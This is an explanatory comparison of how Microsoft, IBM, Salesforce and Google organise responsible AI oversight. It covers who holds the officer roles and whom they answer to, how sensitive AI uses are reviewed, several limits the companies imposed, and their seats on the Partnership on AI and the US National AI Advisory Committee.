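# Responsible AI officers at Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Google: a comparison

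## Who holds the role at each company and to whom they answer

A responsible AI officer is the senior person who leads a company's efforts to keep its AI systems fair, safe, private, transparent and accountable. Large technology firms began appointing them in the late 2010s. Salesforce announced its first in December 2018. Microsoft and IBM began setting up their arrangements in 2019, three years before ChatGPT popularized AI chatbots.

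The title and the job differ from company to company. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, and Salesforce has a chief ethical and humane use officer. IBM relies on a standing board of employees from several departments, led by two co-chairs, to review AI projects. Google divides the work among several executives.

Most of the job is rule-making, advice and review. Microsoft describes it fairly fully in *Responsible AI*, an undated article about AI projects in its own IT department. The company's Office of Responsible AI handles governance, legal questions, public policy and advice on risky uses. The office wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook, and decided that every AI project should be assessed for possible harms. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest revision of the standard, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency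 Report* (2026), and staff reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

The officer rarely has authority over the engineers who build a product, so when a product team rejects the officer's advice, someone senior to both has to settle the dispute. That person can also influence how much the board of directors hears about it. The organisation chart is therefore a good place for an outsider to start when judging how much power an officer has.

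Companies tend to put the job in a legal and policy department, a research department or a product department. In legal and policy, the officer works beside the people who deal with regulators and lawsuits, and usually reports to someone with no sales target for the product in question. But lawyers may hear of a design late, when changing it is expensive. A research department offers technical depth, which matters because measuring whether a model is biased or unsafe is itself a research problem, but researchers seldom control what goes on sale. In a product department, the officer sees plans early and can alter a design before launch, but usually reports to someone who also has to deliver revenue and meet release dates.

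### Microsoft

Natasha Crampton, a lawyer, is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. She used that title to sign the foreword to the 2026 transparency report and for a post on Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog on 1 September 2026. The central programme dates from 2019, when Microsoft issued the first version of its Standard and began reviewing sensitive uses, its term for uses of AI that could seriously affect a person's life chances, safety or human rights.

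Microsoft's most senior internal body for responsible AI is the Responsible AI Council. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. The council holds oversight meetings every quarter. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the business functions, and each has division-level leaders who carry out policy changes. Below those leaders, employees called "champions" help colleagues in the product groups follow the Responsible AI Standard day to day.

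Pairing Smith and Scott brings together the policy and engineering sides of the company and, on paper, puts the council above Crampton's office. Microsoft's article on internal projects describes the office as a compass and the council as having the "hands on the steering wheel". If that description is accurate, Crampton advises on direction and the executives decide, and a disagreement between Smith and Scott would presumably go to Satya Nadella, the chief executive.

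Microsoft's two descriptions of the link to its board of directors do not match. According to the article on internal projects, the Office of Responsible AI "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". In the 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says only that its responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the directors through the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, to show them progress and bring responsible AI into discussions of strategy and risk.

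Reporting to the directors is very different from "engaging" with them. An officer who truly reports to the directors can expect them to have a say in the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal, and can bring them bad news without a manager's permission. Many companies set up internal audit this way for that reason. An officer who "engages" with directors gives them information, but management may well decide what that information includes.

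The smaller claim is more believable. It comes from a dated, formal account of governance with a foreword by Crampton, while the larger claim comes from undated advice for customers. The smaller claim also fits the reporting lines on Microsoft's corporate responsibility page *Reporting governance and approach*, where the leaders of what the company calls its "commitments" report to Smith, who reports to Nadella. "Reports into" probably means only that the office sends reports to the directors.

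It is less clear whether Crampton reports directly to Smith. In 2025 Microsoft created a Trusted Technology Group and, GeekWire reported, moved the Office of Responsible AI into it. The group also took in a unit for privacy, safety and regulatory affairs and another for technology and fundamental rights. Teresa Hutson, who had a law degree and more than 16 years at Microsoft, took charge of the group as corporate vice president. She and Crampton signed the June 2025 post on Microsoft's policy blog introducing that year's transparency report.

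Jenny Lay-Flurrie has probably since replaced Hutson. Lay-Flurrie signed a post on the same blog on 27 October 2026 as vice president, Trusted Technology Group, though a group can have several vice presidents. Finglobe's *Microsoft’s new responsible tech lead on how to humanize high-speed AI development*, apparently a repost of a CNBC article, describes Lay-Flurrie as head of the group. A repost is weak evidence, but it agrees with the byline.

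If the office is still where the 2025 reorganisation put it, Crampton answers to the board of directors through three managers, who are Lay-Flurrie, Smith and Nadella, in ascending order. If Crampton is herself one of the "leaders of our commitments", only Smith and Nadella are between her and the board. Microsoft does not name those leaders, so an outsider cannot tell which is correct. In either case, the job is on the legal and policy side of the company.

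The directors' committee's charter, as Microsoft quotes it, gives the committee a duty to review the company's policies and risks on "responsible artificial intelligence". It also covers environmental sustainability, privacy, digital safety, competition law, trade and national security. All the committee's members are independent directors. Microsoft's *Board Committees*, which the company appears not to have updated since late 2025, lists Penny Pritzker as chair.

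Crampton's counterpart in product development is Sarah Bird, chief product officer of responsible AI. Bird spoke under that title at a San Francisco conference on 4 December 2025, according to Axios' *AI customers demand responsible development, Microsoft exec says* (2025). Microsoft has therefore put the job in two of the three possible places, with one officer responsible for the rules and the other for the products. Employees who distrust both routes can use the company's whistleblower policy, which Microsoft revised over the past year, partly to cover concerns about AI.

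### IBM

IBM gave its AI Ethics Board a mandate in 2019. In a retrospective for the board's fifth anniversary, IBM calls it by its new name, the Responsible Technology Board, and describes it as a multidisciplinary group responsible for governance and decisions on responsible AI. IBM does not say when the name changed, but the old one still appeared in the press in May 2025. The new name suits the board's wider remit, which now includes setting standards for other emerging technologies such as quantum computing.

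For most of that period, outsiders associated the work with Christina Montgomery, a lawyer with about 30 years at the company, which described her as its chief privacy and trust officer. Montgomery ran IBM's programme for AI governance, data and privacy, chaired the AI Ethics Board, testified before Congress on AI regulation and sat on a federal AI advisory committee. In May 2025 General Motors hired her under the same title. An IBM spokesman confirmed her departure but would not discuss whether the company planned to replace her, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025).

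IBM now names Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi as co-chairs of the Responsible Technology Board. Rossi is a computer scientist and has long been one of IBM's public voices on AI ethics. IBM's responsible technology page gives neither of them a job title. Montgomery chaired the board and also held a management post with its own department. Outsiders can see who took over as chair, but it is much less clear who took over the management post, or whether either co-chair has staff or a budget for this work.

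The co-chairs openly compare governance to the brakes on a car, which they say exist to let the driver go faster, not to stop the car. The comparison suggests that they put more weight on helping projects move quickly than on refusing them, although the group is supposed to be able to do the latter. It may, however, be aimed mainly at customers who fear that governance means delay.

It is also unclear to whom the review board now answers. In 2024 IBM described a Policy Advisory Committee of senior leaders that oversaw the board. The company's current responsible technology page covers the board's mission, co-chairs, principles and tools, but doesn't mention a body above it. The committee may still exist, but including it on a chart for December 2026 would be unwise without newer evidence.

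IBM's board has not explicitly assigned AI to any one committee. IBM's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, describes the work of four board committees and does not list AI among the key responsibilities of any of them. The closest fit is the Directors and Corporate Governance Committee, which oversees corporate social responsibility and environmental, social and governance matters. The Audit Committee receives reports on key controls, including cybersecurity. However, Alex Gorsky, the lead independent director, tells shareholders that the whole board oversees IBM's conduct as a responsible business, in which he includes trustworthy AI.

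The same IBM document is more exact about oversight of charitable giving. A chief impact officer runs the programme, answers to the senior vice president for marketing, communications and corporate social responsibility, and regularly briefs the Directors and Corporate Governance Committee. The summaries of committee duties contain no equivalent for responsible AI.

For IBM's annual meeting of 28 April 2026, shareholders proposed that the company produce a report on AI bias. The directors recommended a vote against the proposal. They argued that IBM had already published most of the information, that clients build their own AI systems with IBM's components and get tools from IBM to deal with bias, and that a report would distract management and waste money.

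The first point has some merit, because IBM publishes a catalogue of AI risks and offers free software for testing fairness. But the software helps clients examine their own systems. It doesn't show shareholders how much bias IBM found in its own models, or who at IBM decided that the amount was acceptable. The proposal did bring AI ethics before one identifiable group of directors, because the listed duties of the Directors and Corporate Governance Committee include reviewing shareholder proposals.

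The chief executives of IBM and Microsoft also chair their boards of directors, so even a reporting line that reaches the board ends with a body led by the person who runs the business. IBM addresses this through its lead director, Gorsky, who can call meetings of the independent directors, approves the information that goes to the board, and presides over a session without management at every meeting. Directors could use that session to raise concerns about AI that management would rather not discuss, provided that somebody had told them about those concerns.

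### Salesforce

Salesforce has had the same officer from the start. In December 2018 it announced that Paula Goldman would become its first chief ethical and humane use officer on 7 January 2019 and head a new Office of Ethical and Humane Use. She came from Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, where she had led work on impact investing, which seeks a social benefit as well as a return, and then run a unit on technology and society. She is not a lawyer or an engineer by career. She has a doctorate from Harvard, according to *Paula Goldman*, a panellist biography from MIT Sloan Management Review.

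Paula Goldman of Salesforce first reported to Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer. This put the job outside the three usual places, closer to company culture and far from the engineers. Goldman began as a vice president. A biography that Salesforce updated in February 2026 lists her as an executive vice president of Product, and UN Global Compact's *Paula Goldman*, a speaker page for a 2026 event, matches it.

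The second title, the best available clue to Goldman's current position, suggests that she now works inside the organisation that builds Salesforce's products and probably reports to a product executive. Neither the biography nor Salesforce's description of the office names her superior, and the 2018 announcement is too old to rely on. If this inference is right, she has gained early access to product plans but also now reports to someone responsible for shipping products.

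Salesforce says the office helps teams identify risks and set safeguards, and creates standards, policies, testing programmes and governance structures based on trust, the company's stated first value. The office also works on accessible design for people with disabilities, which is unusual among the four companies.

Salesforce lists the directors' Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee first among the structures that guide how it designs, reviews and deploys AI, followed by an Ethical Use Advisory Council, internal reviews of AI uses and a Human Rights Steering Committee. This is a firmer link to the directors than IBM offers, because it ties a named committee to AI. It is weaker than Microsoft's in one respect, because Microsoft quotes charter language on responsible AI and says that its responsible AI leaders meet its directors' committee, whereas Salesforce does not say who briefs the directors,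 how often, or whether Goldman attends the briefings.

### Google

Google has no post equivalent to those at the other three companies. Two executives, Laurie Richardson of Trust and Safety and Helen King of Google DeepMind, presented its 2026 report on responsible AI together. Trust and Safety deals with abuse and harmful content across Google's products, and Google DeepMind is the laboratory that develops its Gemini models. Judging by their departments, Richardson works closer to the products and King closer to the research.

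Two more senior Google executives are also involved in responsible AI. Google hired James Manyika in 2022 to lead its work on technology and society, directly under the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kent Walker has for years been the company's leading executive for legal affairs and public policy. A responsible AI leader could plausibly take a dispute to either of them, but their seniority and interest in the subject do not establish that she reports to them. King's place in DeepMind suggests that she answers to its leadership, but it is harder to guess whom Richardson answers to.

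Because Google divides the work, people who understand a model can judge it, and people who see how the public misuses a product can judge that product. But an outsider who thinks Google made a bad decision has no single person to hold accountable.

The table is current as of December 2026. "Not stated" means the company's own descriptions of the role do not cover the point, and "unclear" means the evidence does not support an answer.

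| Company | Title | Holder | Department | Direct superior | Directors' committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Chief responsible AI officer | Natasha Crampton | Office of Responsible AI, part of the Trusted Technology Group since 2025 and probably still there | Not stated; probably Jenny Lay-Flurrie, otherwise Brad Smith | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee |
| IBM | Co-chairs, Responsible Technology Board | Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi | Not stated | Not stated; a Policy Advisory Committee oversaw the review board in 2024 | None with AI among its listed key duties; nearest is Directors and Corporate Governance |
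| Salesforce | Chief ethical and humane use officer; executive vice president of Product | Paula Goldman | Office of Ethical and Humane Use, probably within Product | Not stated; Tony Prophet, chief equality officer, in 2019 | Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee |
| Google | No single officer | Laurie Richardson and Helen King share the public role | Trust and Safety (Richardson); Google DeepMind (King) | Unclear for both | Unclear |

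## How review boards and engineering teams decide on sensitive uses

Companies of this size start too many AI projects for senior people to examine each one. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. Much of the work is therefore deciding which projects need senior attention. Someone close to the project judges whether it is routine, and only cases that look dangerous reach people with the authority to refuse them.

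### Microsoft

Microsoft's larger review programme covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software then assigns the requirements the product must meet. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to this process. Without them, a wrong answer could result in requirements that are too lenient for a risky product.

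The Office of Responsible AI runs a smaller programme for sensitive uses. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- Affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might.
- Cause significant physical or psychological injury. Microsoft's example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace.
- Restrict human rights, for instance through cameras in public spaces that discourage people from assembling.

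Microsoft's undated training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* gives the fullest account of what happens next. An employee reports the case through a central tool, which passes it to an embedded champion. The champion and the Office of Responsible AI gather the facts and look for a precedent. If they find none, or need more expertise, the champion takes the case to a working group of Aether, an internal advisory committee. Aether itself can take up harder cases and advise the senior leadership team, which decides the novel, high-impact ones. Microsoft's 2026 account of sensitive-use reviews does not mention Aether, so the module may describe an older arrangement. Neither account explains how a product team could appeal.

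In one case in the module, a law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up prison check-in and verify prisoners' identities as they moved through the building. The working group would not support the traffic stops, because the technology was too immature for anyone to contain the harm from its mistakes. It allowed a trial inside the prison, on condition that people kept control of the system, staff were trained and the customer came back before expanding it. The customer dropped the traffic-stop plan. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* probably describes the same case. It reports that Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras.

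Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019. More than 450 came in the year to June 2026, nearly twice the yearly average before that. Over 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, or similar kinds of autonomy. (A summary page in the same report ties the 30% to generative AI releases, but two fuller passages tie it to sensitive uses.)

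Microsoft does not say, alongside these figures, how many cases it refused or changed. In both of its printed case studies of sensitive-use reviews, the product was released with safeguards. Copilot Cowork, an office agent, needs the user's approval before it sends or alters anything, unless the user gave permission at the outset. Copilot Health asks follow-up questions because reviewers worried that people would leave out important symptoms. The police case shows that the process can stop a use, but an outsider cannot tell from it how often that happens.

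The office also keeps a list of restricted uses, which Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes as subject to specific limits, typically on development or deployment. Microsoft cannot deploy another company's AI application for a use in a restricted category. In 2025, the office launched an Emerging Technologies program for capabilities too new to have formal rules, such as agents that operate a computer. The program gives teams early guidance, and Microsoft does not describe it as having a veto.

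### IBM

At IBM, a focal point first assesses projects in their own business unit. They clear a project if the risk is low, and otherwise complete a formal risk assessment and send it to the review board. The focal point considers who will use the system, whether it could cause harm, whether it complies with privacy law and what the board decided in similar cases. Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, an article on IBM's website, takes these steps from a case study by the research firm Gartner.

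The focal point also has a list of uses that require the board's approval, which Reed does not reproduce. The list is the clearest sign that IBM's board can refuse a project, not just advise on it. In a retrospective on the board's first five years, IBM (2024) adds that reviewers look at the data behind a system and at harmful secondary uses, then set safeguards for the project. According to IBM, the Policy Advisory Committee oversaw the board at the time and helped set the company's tolerance for risk. The committee could presumably overrule the board, though IBM does not say so.

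IBM's review board works within the Integrated Governance Program, the company-wide system for managing data, privacy and AI compliance. The program grew out of work on the European Union's data protection law. Brown reports in *Four strategic shifts to supercharge value creation with your AI governance program* that the review board designed it with IBM's privacy office, data office and regulatory lawyers. Each business unit's AI lead helps to run it. Its catalogue of data sets and models already cleared for possible reuse saves developers a fresh check. The program seems to handle rules and records, leaving judgement on hard cases to the board.

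IBM's retrospective reports that more than 600 technology suppliers had been trained in ethics by the end of 2023, but it does not include the number of projects the board reviewed, changed or refused.

### Salesforce

The best description of Salesforce's process is the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), which two Salesforce employees co-wrote. It mostly covers how the company makes policy. Salesforce prefers to decide a question for a whole product instead of separately for each customer.

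At Salesforce, a case begins when the ethics office spots a problem or an employee raises one by email, on Slack or through a confidential portal. The policy team checks whether an existing rule covers it. If none does, the team asks how directly the company's technology contributes to the harm, how badly the use conflicts with company values, and whether action would help. It also considers the law and what competitors do. The team then takes a recommendation to a subcommittee of the Ethical Use Advisory Council, whose members include front-line employees, executives and paid outside experts. Agreement usually takes several meetings. The council only advises, and in 2022 the company's two chief executives made the final decision.

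If they approve, the rule becomes part of the acceptable use policy that customers must follow. Salesforce now lists a separate acceptable use policy for AI. These policies let the office influence what happens after a sale, which a review before launch cannot do alone.

Its control over Salesforce's own products is harder to judge. In a 2020 account, a Salesforce researcher hoped that teams would grade the risks themselves and hold back a product until they had fixed it. In 2022 the office encouraged product teams to set a goal of submitting a feature for ethics review, which suggests that the review was optional. Salesforce now says its AI systems undergo structured testing and review before launch, and it lists "internal AI use case reviews" among its governance structures. It does not say there who conducts these reviews or who can block a release.

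### Google

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. Applications that use those models go through separate reviews, some by central risk experts and some by forums for particular kinds of application. "Approves" is a stronger word than Microsoft uses for its Office of Responsible AI, and it implies that the forum can refuse a release. But the forum belongs to the laboratory that builds the models, and Google's description does not cover who sits on it, whether its decisions can be appealed or who could overrule it.

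Google does publish some of its reasoning. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds at which a model's abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, could cause severe harm without safeguards. For Gemini 3, Google published a report on how it tested the model against those thresholds and why it judged the model safe to release. Outsiders can learn more about a single decision from this report than from Microsoft's case totals. But a company has little reason to publish such a report for a model it holds back.

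Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The council makes recommendations about long-term risks and benefits, but it has no stated role in approving individual launches.

### A hospital orders an agent that ranks patients

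Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent that reads referrals and ranks patients for specialist appointments. A bad ranking could delay urgent treatment, perhaps more often for some groups than others. The table covers the case where the technology company's own staff build the agent.

| Company | Route to a review | Likely decision-maker | Main unanswered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Qualifies as a sensitive use; prioritising access to healthcare is the company's own example | Office of Responsible AI, or senior leaders if the case is novel | Could the project team go ahead against the office's advice? |
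| IBM | A focal point assesses it and probably escalates it | Responsible Technology Board | Is patient ranking on the list of uses that need the board's approval? |
| Salesforce | Perhaps an internal use-case review; otherwise an employee must raise a concern | Unclear; company leaders if it calls for a new policy | Do use-case reviews cover customers' projects? |
| Google | The model has already passed Launch Review; the agent may need an application review | Central risk experts or an application forum | Does one customer's order count as a launch? |

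Microsoft's review process is the most predictable. Nearly 30% of its sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026 were custom solutions for customers, and nearly 21% of those, or about 28 cases, were in healthcare and life sciences, so its reviewers have probably seen a similar project. IBM's board should see the project too, since John Thomas, a board member, says in IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust* that the board oversees AI solutions IBM implements for clients.

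The hospital could also buy general-purpose tools and build the agent itself. The company's reviewers may then have approved the tools without knowing about the hospital. Microsoft tells customers that they are responsible for how their organisations use AI and must set up their own oversight. Salesforce lets customers adjust its agents' safeguards and how much humans are involved. The vendor's terms and the law would still apply, but the hospital's staff might be the only people to examine the ranking before it affected patients.

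In either case, none of the four companies, in describing its reviews, offers patients a way to see the result or contest it.

### Central review boards and embedded teams

Embedded teams are almost certainly faster. A focal point can clear a simple project without waiting for a meeting, while Salesforce's full advisory council met only once a quarter in 2022, though smaller groups met more often. Good measurements are scarce. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* estimates that better data standards helped cut the time needed to clear data for use by 58% for outside data and 62% for IBM's own, but these figures do not show that ethics reviews became faster.

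Embedded staff also know more about the product and how customers will use it. At Microsoft, the responsible AI staff who work on custom solutions submitted about 30% of all sensitive-use cases, many of which a central office might never have found. Salesforce similarly moved its ethics office into the product organisation to influence design more directly.

A central board is somewhat more independent than embedded reviewers, who may have to delay a colleague's launch and then keep working with that colleague. But central boards include product people too. In 2024, IBM's included the general manager for product management in data and AI software. Salesforce's outside experts are further from the business than anyone in the other companies' review processes, but they can only advise.

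Microsoft mixes the two approaches in its testing. A central "red team", independent of the product groups, looks for weaknesses by attacking the products that Microsoft rates as high risk. Product teams generally test the rest themselves. The red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, compared with nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a partly overlapping year, so it probably never tested most products.

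Embedded teams should find risky projects, and a central body should decide the serious ones. Microsoft and IBM both roughly do this. The weak point is the first screening, because the central body cannot refuse a project that nobody sends it. The most useful missing figure may be how many projects passed screening as low risk and later caused trouble.

### Four limits and who set them

**Microsoft and the Israeli military.** In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review, supported by an outside firm's fact-finding, had found no evidence to date that its cloud and AI products had helped to target or harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian published allegations of mass surveillance by a Microsoft customer. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* identifies the customer as Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence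 unit whose system reportedly captured recordings of millions of phone calls a day. Microsoft opened another review. On 25 September Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* reports the preliminary finding that the unit had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

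Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the decision and was senior enough to make it, but it is unclear which internal body, if any, recommended it. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* treats the episode as a matter of human rights due diligence, the checks a company makes on whether its business contributes to abuses. The sensitive-use process may not have applied to much of the episode, since storing recordings is an ordinary cloud service and the triggers for that process concern AI.

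Information also seems not to have reached the top of the company. Microsoft says that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, did not know what kind of data the unit intended to store. When the company finished its inquiry in June 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that Microsoft would change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. That change makes sense if staff close to the contract knew things their managers did not.

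Microsoft faced outside pressure throughout. Protesters occupied Smith's office in August 2025, and shareholders voted down a proposal that December to assess the company's human rights checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). In a new shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026), a faith-based justice group, argues that the checks are ineffective. The withdrawal shows that Microsoft can cut off a powerful customer, but it is poor evidence that the company's routine reviews work, because it took a newspaper investigation to expose the problem.

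Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told Congress in a letter of 8 June 2020 that the company would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Krishna condemned its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Aragon Research's *IBM's Decision and the Ethics of Facial Recognition*. IBM's AI Ethics Board already existed, but its part in the decision is unclear. IBM's five-year retrospective does not mention the exit, even in its chapter on the board's influence, which would be a strange omission if the board had led the decision. Public pressure on the whole industry explains the decision at least as well. By July 2020 Microsoft and Amazon had also stopped selling the technology to police, according to Biometric Update's *World Economic Forum, EU push for human-centered AI regulatory framework*.

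**Salesforce and firearms.** In 2019 Salesforce barred customers from using its e-commerce software to sell assault weapons to private individuals. Of the restrictions compared here, this one most closely matches a company's stated process. Salesforce and the World Economic Forum both credit the ethics office's research and consultation. Neither says who approved the rule, though under the company's 2022 procedure it would have been the chief executives. The rule has little to do with AI, but it forced retailers that sold these weapons to individuals to either stop or switch software.

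Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the company's AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles included a pledge not to design AI for weapons. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external council to advise on applying the principles. Employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

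Google removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika explained the new version in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Google has not made clear whether any review forum considered the change beforehand. In the foreword to the 2026 progress report, Laurie Richardson writes that the revision reflects Google's "latest understanding" of AI's opportunities and risks, and does not mention weapons.

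## Seats on the Partnership on AI and the US National AI Advisory Committee

Employees of all four companies have sat on outside bodies that publish guidance on AI or advise governments. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members are companies, universities and civil society groups. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a US government committee that advises the President. Neither can stop a company from launching a product.

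### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and each took a seat on its ten-member board of directors. Fortune (2016) reported that the group planned to do research and recommend good practice, and did not intend to lobby governments. Apple and six non-profit directors joined the board in early 2017. Salesforce became an ordinary partner that May, one of 22 new organisations that the Partnership announced together. Richard Socher, its chief scientist, represented Salesforce because Paula Goldman had not yet joined the company.

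Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Google and DeepMind share one seat and take turns filling it. The directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude. The Partnership says this keeps them from dictating recommendations, even when a recommendation would hurt the founding companies' profits.

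Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, was the founding chair of the Partnership on AI's board of directors. When his term ended in 2024, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's responsible AI officer, joined the board. IBM's seat instead passed from someone in responsible AI to someone in public policy. Francesca Rossi, now co-chair of IBM's review board, was a founding director of the Partnership and served until about 2025. The Partnership then named Roslyn Docktor, who runs IBM's public policy work on technology and has testified before legislators. Helen King took over the DeepMind seat in the same round of appointments. None of the four companies holds the chair or a vice-chair's post in the leadership the Partnership announced in 2026.

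A company that wants to join the Partnership on AI applies to the group's board of directors and, if accepted, makes a charitable contribution every year. The Partnership does not state the amount on its governance page. In return, partners can attend meetings, help write guidance and sit on steering committees. Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* puts membership at 142 and presents adopting the group's recommendations as one way to take part, not as a condition of membership.

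Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft as partners. Salesforce is not on that list or the previous year's. Salesforce (2025) named many outside councils, alliances and pledges it had joined, but not the Partnership.

Salesforce still works with the Partnership on AI, though it seems to have let its membership lapse by the end of 2024. They ran workshops together on how businesses adopt AI, and Goldman became one of the first members of the steering committee that followed. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, called the committee "a new group of Partners" when it launched. She was probably speaking loosely, because another of the first members came from a New York medical school that, like Salesforce, is not on the partner list. Kathy Baxter now represents Salesforce on the committee, alongside Reena Jana of Google and Alex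 Kessler of Microsoft, according to Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI*.

### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, left the Partnership in 2020 after about a year. When it joined, it had argued that ethical principles were only a first step and needed to be backed by binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the group. It had seen no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

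Access Now and the Partnership also disagreed about policy. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition without taking a position on its use. Its members included the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigned for bans, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology. Because the Partnership works by consensus, it was unlikely to endorse a ban while it had those members.

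Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the group had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat (2020) that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, and pointed to Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most effect.

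Her reply is reasonable about the pace of change but does little to answer the main complaint. A company gives up much less by joining a contest to detect other people's deepfakes than by withdrawing a product. The Partnership could take a firm line when it chose to, as it did when it opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress provided for NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, set it up in late 2021, according to Nextgov's *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board* (2022). Under the act, the committee advises on American competitiveness in AI, the state of the science, the workforce and the government's own AI programme. Members serve unpaid three-year terms, and the secretary can give them a second.

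In April 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, including an employee of each of the four companies. James Manyika of Google was vice chair. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Paula Goldman of Salesforce were members, and Goldman also chaired the working group on generative AI, according to a World Economic Forum profile. By affiliation, 12 of the 27 worked for companies that make, sell or audit AI or other software. A thirteenth, Victoria Espinel, led a software trade association, which left the industry one member short of a majority. Most of the others came from universities and non-profits, and one came from the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation.

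In its first annual report, in May 2023, the committee urged the government to fund AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and to encourage agencies and companies to adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harms of AI systems. The committee also called for filling vacant AI posts in government, giving more researchers access to computing power, and training workers. These recommendations would require much more action from the government than from AI companies.

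The committee's status since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 is unclear. The first members' terms would have ended that spring unless they were reappointed, and Goldman's OECD biography now describes her membership in the past tense. This is consistent with the committee having lapsed or having replaced its members. The President cannot abolish the committee alone because it was established by statute. But the commerce secretary appoints its members, so an administration could leave it inactive by not filling the seats.

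### The companies and the officers

The table lists the main seats, including those on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from October 2023 to September 2024. Crampton was a member, and Manyika was one of its two co-chairs. The body's proposals included an international scientific panel on AI.

| Company | Person | Body | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz | Partnership on AI | Founding chair, board of directors | Until 2024 |
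| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Partnership on AI | Director | From 2024 |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | UN advisory body | Member | 2023–2024 |
| Microsoft | Ashley Llorens | NAIAC | Member | From April 2022; end date unclear |
| IBM | Francesca Rossi | Partnership on AI | Founding director | Until about 2025 |
| IBM | Roslyn Docktor | Partnership on AI | Director | From 2025 or 2026 |
| IBM | Christina Montgomery | NAIAC | Member | From April 2022; left IBM in May 2025 |
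| Salesforce | Richard Socher | Partnership on AI | Company representative, not a director | From May 2017; end date unclear |
| Salesforce | Paula Goldman | Partnership on AI | Steering committee member | From 2025; since replaced |
| Salesforce | Paula Goldman | NAIAC | Member; chair of generative AI working group | From April 2022; has since left |
| Google | Greg Corrado | Partnership on AI | Director | Early 2020s |
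| Google DeepMind | Thore Graepel | Partnership on AI | Director | Early 2020s |
| Google DeepMind | Ben Coppin | Partnership on AI | Director | Until about 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Helen King | Partnership on AI | Director | From 2025 |
| Google | James Manyika | NAIAC | Vice chair | From April 2022; end date unclear |
| Google | James Manyika | UN advisory body | Co-chair | 2023–2024 |

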